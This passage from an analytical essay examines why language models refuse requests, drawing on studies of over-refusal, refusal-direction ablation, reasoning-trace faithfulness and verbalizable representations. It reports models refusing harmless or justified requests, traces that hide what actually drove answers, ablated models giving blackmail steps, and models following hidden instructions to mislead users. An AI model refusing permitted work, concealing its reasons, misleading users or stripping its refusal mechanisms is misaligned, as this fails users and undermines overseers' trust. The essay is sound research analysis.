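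Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a Google model, wrote the requests. Each user had to ask for help doing the forbidden thing, because a request for help with a complaint would have been too easy to grant. Language models then screened out any case in which a reasonable person could defend the bad rule, or in which the method of evasion, such as forgery, gave an independent reason to refuse. Pattison and colleagues put the remaining 1,290 cases to 18 model configurations from seven families, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.

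GPT-5.4 judged the replies without being told which model had written them. It classified each as concrete help, a flat refusal, or a deflection, which offers sympathy or alternatives but not what the user asked for. Pattison and colleagues count deflections as refusals. The judge also recorded whether each reply examined whether the rule deserved to be followed. Saying "I understand this is frustrating" didn't count as examining the rule.

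The models refused 75.4% of the requests to evade bad rules. They helped with the other 24.6%, compared with 4.2% of the control requests. They examined whether the rule deserved compliance in 57.5% of their replies about bad rules and 4.5% of those about good ones. They also did so in 56.5% of their refusals to help evade bad rules.

These figures imply that models helped in about 26% of the replies that examined the rule and about 23% of those that didn't. Whether a model discussed the defect therefore made almost no difference to whether it helped, which looks like recognition without reaction. But the percentages pool very different models, which could hide a link within each model. Human reviewers also found that the judge credited replies with examining the rule too often, although it was nearly always right when it found no examination. The true share of refusals that acknowledge a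 defect is therefore probably below 56.5%.

The defect in the rule is a con-reason, meaning a consideration against refusing. Ruben and Payton disagree about what a con-reason causes when other considerations outweigh it. But if a defect would make no difference however serious it was, the model recognises it and gives it no weight, rather than outweighing it.

The data don't show that the weight is zero. Models helped nearly six times as often with bad rules as with good ones, so something about the bad-rule cases made them help more. It may not have been the defect, because the control cases are different stories, and the instructions for them warned against making the user too sympathetic. Pattison and colleagues collected every reply at the setting that always picks the most probable token, so a defect could have made many of the refusals less likely without changing any of them, like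 the outweighed con-reason in the toy model.

The defects also differ in how they count against refusing. A junta's lack of authority undercuts the reason to obey its curfew, whereas an emergency outweighs a rule that remains valid. Models helped most often when the authority was illegitimate (32.9%) and least often when the user had a justified exception (22.7%). Models may respond more to undercutting than to outweighing, though Pattison and colleagues suggest that claims about authority may just be easier for models to follow.

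The differences between models were large. GPT-5.4 configurations helped with between 7.7% and 10.8% of the bad-rule requests, and switching on GPT-5.4's extended reasoning made no real difference. Grok 4 helped with 58.0%, but also with 33.5% of the control requests. The gap of 24.5 percentage points is wider than the 20-point gap for all models together, which might suggest that Grok distinguishes bad rules from good ones better than the average. As with the toy model, it is better to compare scores than percentages. The score for helping differs between bad and good rules by

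$$\ln\frac{0.246}{0.754} - \ln\frac{0.042}{0.958} \approx 2.0$$

for all models together, and by only 1.0 for Grok. This supports the verdict of Pattison and colleagues that Grok is more permissive, not more discriminating.

Models also refused less often when a case did not require dangerous knowledge, but they still refused most of these cases. The screening marked 57.4% of the bad-rule cases as needing knowledge that is dangerous in its own right, such as how to break into computer systems. Models refused 59.6% of the remaining cases, which implies that they refused about 87% of the marked ones.

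### Harmless requests that look harmful

Developers usually encounter insensitive refusals as *over-refusal*, in which a model trained to refuse harmful requests also refuses harmless ones that resemble them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. A common test, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe requests and 200 unsafe ones, according to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026). Another study, which Pattison and colleagues cite, ranked 32 models by how safe they were and by how often they refused harmless requests. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean the same order, so models that refuse more harmful requests mostly seem to refuse more harmless ones too.

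Harmless requests can look harmful for different reasons. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) lists 18 types of these requests that its researchers used as training examples, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, safe targets, fiction and professional contexts. The Python question involves no harm, so a model could refuse it as too dangerous only if it misunderstood what the programmer wants to kill. A shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for is more like the nurse, because a thief could use the answer. A model that refuses the shopkeeper might be giving too much weight to a real danger.

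Training could produce such refusals without any mistake of that kind. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) starts from the harmful requests that developers use in refusal training and removes the words that express the harmful purpose. The harmless wording that remains is called a *refusal trigger*. If many of the harmful requests began with "Give me step-by-step instructions", for instance, training might connect that phrase to refusals too. In the models' internal representations, harmless requests that the models refused lay closer to these triggers than harmless requests that they answered. This is a correlation, but it fits the earlier finding that models often refuse harmless requests that they internally represent as harmless.

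Even justified refusals depend partly on things that aren't reasons. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that removing the markers that chat software adds after the user's message reduced refusals of harmful requests from 96% to 59% in Llama3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2. The requests were as dangerous as before. The markers may be a background condition, much as Ruth can't refuse a request before she realises that someone is waiting for her answer. But if refusal depended only on harm, removing the markers wouldn't have led the models to help with more of the requests.

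### Messages about suicide

Someone who tells a chat model that she is thinking of suicide is usually not asking for anything dangerous, and turning her away is more likely to cause harm than answering her. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models more than 3,200 social-media posts about suicide or self-harm. They counted a reply as a refusal if it declined outright or contained only a referral, a disclaimer or something generic. By this measure, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, refused between 21% and 28% of the posts, depending on the source, and Llama 3.1 8B refused between 9.5% and 19%. Most of the other models rarely refused.

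In one condition, the researchers then added labels to the prompt for what each post expressed, such as loneliness or suicidal intent. Llama's refusals of posts from Reddit fell from 12.9% to 1.2%. They should have risen if the topic of suicide simply triggered refusals, because the labels stated the topic more plainly. The labels may have made it clearer that the writer was in distress, though they may also have made the prompt look like a different task. But the share of Llama's replies with at least one problem from a checklist of 29, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving wrong information, rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Adding a protocol written by clinicians for how to respond reduced both problems and refusals.

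To find out how these refusals come about, the researchers computed a refusal direction from ordinary harmful and harmless requests, excluding any about suicide or self-harm. They then removed this direction from the activations of Phi and Llama while the models processed the posts. They chose sets of posts for which refusals were especially common. On the Reddit posts, Llama's refusals fell from 34.0% to 0.3%, and Phi's from 35.3% to 18.6%. Phi's flat refusals almost disappeared. Removing a random direction had much smaller effects.

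So the switch that operates in refusals of harmful requests also operates here, but this doesn't show what activated it. The models may have misclassified the posts as harmful requests, or words about suicide may have triggered refusals directly. Goel and colleagues note that they haven't shown the first. They could investigate it by measuring harmfulness separately from refusal, as *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* did.

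Removing the direction also didn't give the models a reason to engage. The share of Phi's replies that mentioned the risk of suicide fell from 50% to 38%, and the share with at least one problem rose from 45% to 71%. Someone who stopped turning people away because she saw that they needed help would presumably mention the risk more often and give fewer replies with problems.

The researchers also tested whether the clinicians' protocol reduced refusals *through* this direction. They measured how far the protocol moved the activations along it. They then subtracted that amount from the activations when the protocol was absent, and added it back when the protocol was present. The table shows how often Phi refused.

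| Source of the posts | No protocol | No protocol, shift subtracted | Protocol | Protocol, shift added back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 35.3% | 15.2% | 1.7% | 10.5% |
| Self-harm detection dataset | 37.4% | 16.3% | 18.5% | 47.0% |
| X | 39.9% | 24.6% | 21.7% | 52.9% |

In Phi, changing what the prompt gave the model reason to do seems to have affected refusals partly through the refusal direction. Random shifts of the same size didn't have these effects. In Llama, random shifts reduced refusals about as much as the measured shift did, and adding the measured shift back under the protocol didn't restore refusals, so the protocol must have worked mostly through some other mechanism.

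### Three readings of an insensitive refusal

A refusal that persists when harm is absent or outweighed might have no reason. This is the most plausible view of the refusal to explain how to kill a Python process, particularly if the model internally represents the request as harmless. The word "kill" caused the refusal, but the word doesn't count in favour of refusing. Even if training connected the word to refusals because it is associated with harm, a state that responds only to the word doesn't represent danger.

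The model might instead have a different reason from the one we expected. In *Blind Refusal*, the obvious candidate is that the user wants to break a rule. A model that gave this decisive weight would resemble Ruth after her resolution. It would refuse to help the junta's subjects, but for a reason. Other candidates are the legal risk to the user and doubt about whether her story is true. Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal*, a newsletter article about the study, reports that Claude and Gemini often considered how far to trust the user and the consequences of helping. The judge classified about 70% of the replies that didn't help as mentioning some harm independent of the rule. Pattison and colleagues think this figure is too high, and their reviewers agreed that the judge identified such harms too often. Even if the true figure were half that, many of these refusals wouldn't be simply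 blind.

A developer's interests could also influence refusals. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) describes an 86-turn conversation in which a model analysed other companies but repeatedly claimed it could not evaluate its own provider. Because this is a single conversation and Lee makes no claim about what happened inside the model, it only illustrates the possibility.

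The model might instead have a reason but weigh it badly. It refuses the shopkeeper because a thief could use the answer, which is a real consideration, but gives too little weight to how unlikely that is. Some of the results on bad rules fit this reading. Danger increased refusals and defects in the rules apparently reduced them, as we would expect if both had some influence but the defects had too little.

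These readings can all be true of the same model, and sometimes of the same refusal, so it is more useful to find tests that distinguish them in a particular case than to ask which is true of refusals in general.

### Prompts and measurements that would separate them

*Blind Refusal* includes the example of a housing association that banned satellite dishes in 1996, when they were six feet wide, and now applies the ban to laptop-sized dishes in an area with no other internet service. Suppose a resident asks a model how to hide one on the roof of a shared building, where it might come loose and hit somebody, and the model refuses. Changing one detail of the request at a time should then produce different results depending on which reading of the refusal is correct.

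| Change to the request | A reaction to suspicious words | "This breaks a rule" | The risk of injury, weighed too heavily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same facts, without words such as "hide" and "get caught" | answers | refuses | refuses |
| Same words, but the association has lifted the ban | refuses | answers | refuses |
| Ban still in force, but the dish stands on the ground | refuses | refuses | answers |
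| Ban and risk unchanged, but the need for a connection becomes more and more urgent | refuses | refuses, unless the rule can be outweighed | answers eventually |

A single set of prompts would prove little, because any added sentence changes other features too, as in Ward and colleagues' C-4 example. The researcher would need to test many wordings and many kinds of rule. She would also need to record the probability of a refusal, not just the most likely reply, to detect effects too small to change the answer. The model is giving urgency some weight if that probability falls steadily as the urgency grows, and none if it stays the same, even if the reply expresses sympathy.

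Internal measurements could settle cases that the model's replies leave open. A low harm score on the original request would count against the explanation that the model gives the risk too much weight. The researcher could also look for a direction that distinguishes requests to break a rule from similar requests where no rule applies, and check that it works for rules she didn't use to find it. She could then copy the direction's value from a request where the ban has been lifted into one where it is in force. If the model now helps, its refusal depended on that direction, and the case that it refused because the request broke a rule becomes much stronger.

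The same approach would show how the model handles the defect. If no internal state distinguishes an obsolete ban from a sensible one, the model hasn't recognised the defect. If such a state exists but setting it to its ordinary values never changes the score for refusing, that suggests the model has recognised the defect and given it no weight, though the effect might run through another state. If the score falls, but not far enough to prevent a refusal, the model has weighed the defect, but probably badly. Nobody outside the companies can run these tests on GPT-5.4 or Claude, but outsiders can run them on Qwen 3.5, GLM 5 and Nemotron 3, which Pattison and colleagues also tested, because the weights are public.

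## Whether the reasons a model states are the causes of its refusal

Suppose the model refuses the nurse, and when she asks why, it replies that somebody could come to harm. This reply names the possible harm (H) as the reason, but it could still be wrong about why the model refused. Davidson's poisoner shows that people can be mistaken about which of their motives led them to act, and a model's stated reason could be mistaken in the same way.

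### Explaining a decision already made

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that a model that doesn't write out its reasoning has to decide whether to refuse before its first word. Models occasionally change course later, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did after it began explaining how to make a bomb. But when a refusal opens with an apology and then mentions harm, the sentence about harm can't have caused the apology.

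The explanation may still be true. Ruth also explains her refusals after she has made them. Later tokens can draw on the activations from earlier ones, so the state that carries H might cause both the apology and the later sentence about harm. Alternatively, the drug name might cause the apology, and the model might then give the nurse the same explanation, word for word, because that explanation usually follows such apologies in its training examples.

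People's explanations have the same weakness. In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe how shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone who was asked about it denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by applying a general theory of what would plausibly cause it, which is why outside observers tend to guess the same explanations.

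The researchers discovered the effect of position on shoppers' choices by comparing many choices, which no single shopper could do. A model's explanation for a refusal can be tested in a similar way, by changing the danger or the drug name in the request and seeing which change makes the model answer.

### When the reasoning comes first

A reasoning model writes a passage of reasoning, called a *trace*, before it answers, so any reasons in the trace come early enough to cause a refusal. To test whether the trace affects the outcome, Yamaguchi and colleagues gave four open models 2,446 requests, some clearly harmful and some borderline. Three of the models had learned to reason by *distillation*, meaning their developers trained them to imitate larger models. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, had learned partly by trial and error.

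Each model wrote five traces for each request and five answers for each trace. A separate copy of GPT-OSS-20B scored the answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full and detailed compliance, without seeing the traces. Let $D_i$ be the standard deviation of all the scores for request $i$, and $D_{ij}$ the standard deviation of only those that follow trace $j$. The comparison is between two averages:

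$$\operatorname{mean}_i\,(D_i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \operatorname{mean}_i\big(\operatorname{mean}_j\,(D_{ij})\big)$$

The first figure is calculated over all requests. The second is calculated over the traces for each request, and then over the requests. If the choice of trace strongly affects the outcome, the second figure should be much smaller than the first.

| Model | Variation over all answers | Variation once the trace is fixed | Fall |
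|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

Some of this fall would occur even if the traces made no difference. Suppose a model refuses in 24 of 25 answers and complies fully in one. The standard deviation of all 25 scores is 0.20, but the average standard deviation within each of the five traces is 0.08, because four of them have no variation. The one different answer doesn't show that its trace caused the compliance. The fall for GPT-OSS-20B is too large to be explained this way, but the other three falls might be partly explained by it.

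Individual requests give clearer evidence. When the Llama-based DeepSeek model received a request about identity theft, two of its five traces each led to compliance in all ten further answers, and the other three each led to refusal in all ten. This pattern is very unlikely to arise by chance, so the model can't have decided whether to comply before it began to reason. GPT-OSS-20B showed the same pattern on some borderline requests, but its answers varied little overall because it refused most requests whatever it wrote in its trace. For those requests, the experiment can't show whether the model decided before reasoning or its reasoning always reached the same conclusion.

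A complete trace usually contains the decision as well as the stated reasons. If its last line is "must refuse", a refusal shows that the model acted on its conclusion, but not that the reasons earlier in the trace led to that conclusion.

### The opening sentence

To find where in the trace the outcome is settled, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut traces off after each sentence and had the model finish each one ten times. For each of two models, they chose 32 requests for which different traces led to different outcomes. In GPT-OSS-20B, the variation in outcomes fell gradually as the reasoning went on. In the Llama-based DeepSeek model, it fell sharply within the first few sentences, often after the first.

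They then gave the DeepSeek model an opening sentence and had it continue 15 times. For the request about identity theft, an opening in which the model wrote that it was trying to work out how someone might commit the crime led to an average score of 0.98, while one in which it wrote that someone was asking it how to commit the crime led to 0.00. The same two sentences led to scores of 1.00 and 0.13 in the other DeepSeek model, which had learned from the same larger model.

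Neither sentence gives a reason for or against answering, and both name the crime. The clearest difference is that only the second mentions someone making a request. The pattern recurred with a request to create a hoax website. Two openings that mentioned the user asking for it led to 0.00, while two in which the model wrote only that it needed to create one, or to figure out how, led to 0.60 and 0.77. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for particular harms triggered a refusal only when combined with features for a conversation with a user. The opening sentence might play a similar role here by signalling that there is a request to refuse. If so, it would be a background condition for refusing and not a consideration in favour of it.

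On these requests, the DeepSeek model often wrote its reasons after the outcome was nearly settled, much as a model without a reasoning trace apologizes first and then explains why. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may teach a model to reproduce the form of deliberation without all of its function. They can't confirm this because GPT-OSS-20B is larger than the distilled models and was also trained differently.

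### What the internal signal still does

Written reasoning doesn't replace the internal signals that earlier experiments found. Yamaguchi and colleagues computed two refusal directions for each of the same four models, one from the tokens at the end of the prompt and one from the whole trace. The two directions generally had low cosine similarity. On 487 new requests, removing the trace-based direction reduced GPT-OSS-20B's refusal rate from 93.4% to 3.5%, and the Llama-based DeepSeek model's from 38.7% to 0.4%.

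The removal also lowered scores on tests of mathematics and reasoning, typically by 5% to 30%. When the direction from the end of the prompt was removed instead, GPT-OSS-20B failed to finish about 40% of its traces on a small set of requests that all four models normally refuse. So a model might stop refusing partly because it can no longer reason well enough to recognize what is wrong with a request.

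The internal signal may affect refusals partly through the written reasons. Asked about equipment for an illegal drug laboratory, GPT-OSS-20B normally wrote that the request was disallowed. With the signal removed, it wrote that the user might be a scientist and then gave advice. The stated reasons changed along with the reply, as expected if the model acts on them.

In another example, Qwen3-8B with the direction removed was asked for a guide to blackmailing someone. It still wrote in its trace that blackmail is illegal in some places, but its reply warned about the law and then gave the steps. Stating a strong reason for refusing was therefore not sufficient for a refusal. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, the model may have recognised the reason but did not react to it.

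### Reasoning from a written policy

OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with a method called *deliberative alignment*. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, the model first learns from examples to recall a written safety policy and reason about how it applies to a request. It then learns by trial and error, with rewards from a judge model that takes safety into account. When somebody asked GPT-OSS-20B how to poison neighbourhood pets, it wrote that policy disallowed instructions that facilitate wrongdoing and concluded that it had to refuse.

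Of the evidence so far, this comes closest to meeting the demanding view's requirements. A harmfulness feature only makes a refusal more likely, but this trace includes a consideration presented as counting against answering, followed by the conclusion. This evidence also weakens one objection to treating networks like skilled people. The phone user could unlock her phone without thinking because she had once followed the rule explicitly, and a model trained in this way has also worked through explicit rules.

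But a model can write "so we must refuse" without meeting Boghossian's taking condition, just as his depressive could say "I'm having fun, so there is much suffering in the world" out of habit. To check whether the model relies on the rule it cites, a researcher could keep the trace up to the citation, edit the rule to permit the request, and let the model finish. If the model then answers, the refusal depended on the stated rule. If it writes that the request is permitted but still refuses, something else caused the refusal.

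The consideration in the trace also differs from H, because GPT-OSS-20B wrote that policy disallows the request. A pharmacist might likewise refuse the nurse because of her employer's rules, without thinking about anyone getting hurt. She would still have a reason, but her refusal would respond to different changes. If the policy changed to allow the request and the danger stayed the same, a model that refuses because of the policy should answer, while one that refuses because of H should still refuse. If the developer wrote the policy to prevent harm, preventing harm might be the developer's reason and not the model's.

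### Reasoning that leaves out a cause

Even a reasoning trace that influences the answer can omit something else that influenced it. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that reasoning models often conceal factors that clearly affect their answers. In that research, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. In the remaining cases, the reasoning resembles a shopper's account of the stockings, since it justifies the choice without mentioning the cause that the experimenters knew about.

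A trace can also have no effect on the refusal, which is a different failure from omitting a cause. A model that mentions H but omits the drug name may have refused because of both, so its stated reason would be true but incomplete. If the trace has no effect, nothing written in it caused the refusal, though H might have caused it without going through the trace.

Li and colleagues tested for this in Qwen 3-4B, a small reasoning model, using requests for music playlists, some of which broke rules about harm or hate. They inserted a flawed step halfway through each trace. In "hard" cases this made the model's performance much worse, while in "easy" cases the model ignored the change. They also computed a safety direction from pairs of safe and unsafe requests and measured, at each step of the reasoning, how closely the model's activations lined up with it:

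$$\alpha_s = \cos(\mathbf{h}_s, \mathbf{v})$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_s$ is the average activation during step $s$ and $\mathbf{v}$ is the safety direction. The flawed step changed $\alpha_s$ for several steps afterwards in hard cases, but only slightly and briefly in easy cases. Li and colleagues call the reasoning in easy cases decorative.

The researchers had already sorted the cases by whether the flawed step affected the outcome, so its more lasting internal effects in the hard cases aren't surprising. They also chose the direction partly because removing it suppressed refusals, so it may represent refusal more than danger. Still, the results suggest that one model can use its written reasoning on some requests and write it without using it on others. The nurse's question is borderline, so the model's reasoning trace may be more likely to affect its answer there than on an obviously dangerous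 request.

The findings from these open models may also not apply to the leading commercial models, which neither Li and colleagues nor Yamaguchi and colleagues tested.

### Considerations a model could put into words

A state such as a harmfulness feature may have no connection to anything the model can report, and the reason the model states may not be connected to what caused the refusal. A third possibility is a state that the model isn't putting into words but could. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) looked for such states in Anthropic's Claude models.

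They measured how a small change to the activations at one layer affects the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones, and averaged this over a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual final step, which turns activations into scores for words, ranks the words that the activation tends to make the model produce at some point. Averaging over many texts picks out the words the model is generally likely to produce, rather than those it produces next in a particular text. Gurnee and colleagues call these representations *verbalizable*. They account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations, and typically about 25 are active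 at once.

These representations also affect reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Asked to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 represented "spider" internally and answered 8. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component with "ant", it answered 6. They then split the representation of each intermediate idea in 90 similar questions into a verbalizable part and the rest. Swapping only the verbalizable part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time. Swapping the rest did so 28% of the time, and 6% when they also held the verbalizable part fixed.

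One of their examples resembles the nurse's case. A user mentions having taken some Tylenol and says that the pain has gone. The words at the top of the list included "safe" when the dose was 1,000 mg, a standard amount, and "unsafe" and "dangerous" when it was 8,000 mg. These words appeared while the model was still reading the user's message, before the user had asked for anything. The version of the model without the later training had only words such as "pain" and "feels" at the same point. So a model can represent that something is dangerous, in a form it could state, before it writes a reply.

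A model can also leave a consideration of this kind unstated. Gurnee and colleagues found questions on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a clear preference, such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap, and started its reply with the option it didn't prefer. The word "BUT" became much more prominent internally than when they started the reply with the preferred option or a factual error. Yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had been given. If "BUT" marks an objection, the objection had no visible effect on those replies. It might be a reason against the reply that was outweighed, but nobody has tested whether it made the reply any less likely.

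A verbalizable representation isn't necessarily a cause of what the model did. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, the word "Spanish" was active internally whatever the task. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked to name the language, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to do that. In another experiment, the model broke lines at a consistent width without any number appearing among its verbalizable representations. When it was asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and replacing those in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement had no effect on where it broke the lines.

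This shows how Nisbett and Wilson's problem could arise in a network. When the nurse asks "Why did you refuse?", the question might cause the model to represent "danger" in a form it can report, even if an automatic reaction to the drug name had caused the refusal. The explanation would then match a real internal state, but one that arose after the refusal and so couldn't have caused it. A researcher should therefore look for the representation of "dangerous" while the model is reading the original request, and replace it there with the representation of "safe". If the model then answers, the refusal depended on a consideration the model could have stated. Gurnee and colleagues' main experiments don't include this test on refusals of harmful requests.

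Researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task to ask for them, but did not train its behavior when uninterrupted. They then tested it in 100 roles that contained a hidden instruction to mislead the user, scoring it 1 for promoting the hidden aim and 0 for refusing and telling the user about it. After the training, its average score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, almost entirely because it refused and disclosed the aim more often. Its internal representations of words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had also become more active. Removing 63 of these representations raised the score to 0.23.

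The same removal also raised the original model's score, from 0.38 to 0.48, so not all of the trained model's rise reflects what the training added. Still, training the model in what to say *if asked* changed what it did when nobody asked, apparently in part through representations of what it might have said. This is some evidence that a model's stated reasons and the causes of its behavior can come from the same source.

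Severin Schroeder holds that a person's reason is what she can honestly give as her reason. This view is hard to apply to models because an honest answer has to match something, and it was unclear what a model's answer could match. Verbalizable representations also help with this difficulty. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues added a representation such as "lightning" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a message asking whether it detected an implanted thought. In most trials, the model correctly reported which representation had been added. Another model that read only the conversation couldn't have known this, so a model's reports about itself can draw on more than the text. If a model cited developer policy as its reason for refusing while "danger" was the active representation, its reply could then count as dishonest, or at least mistaken. Schroeder wouldn't accept, though, that the representation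 has to have caused the refusal.

The demanding view requires more than a verbalizable representation of danger. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method yields a list of separate concepts and doesn't show how the model combines them. A list containing "dose", "dangerous" and "nurse" fits both the thought that answering her would be dangerous and the thought that *not* answering her would be. Only the first counts against giving her the figure. A verbalizable representation of danger is therefore a middle case between a carried consideration and a stated reason, and the model need not represent the danger as a reason.
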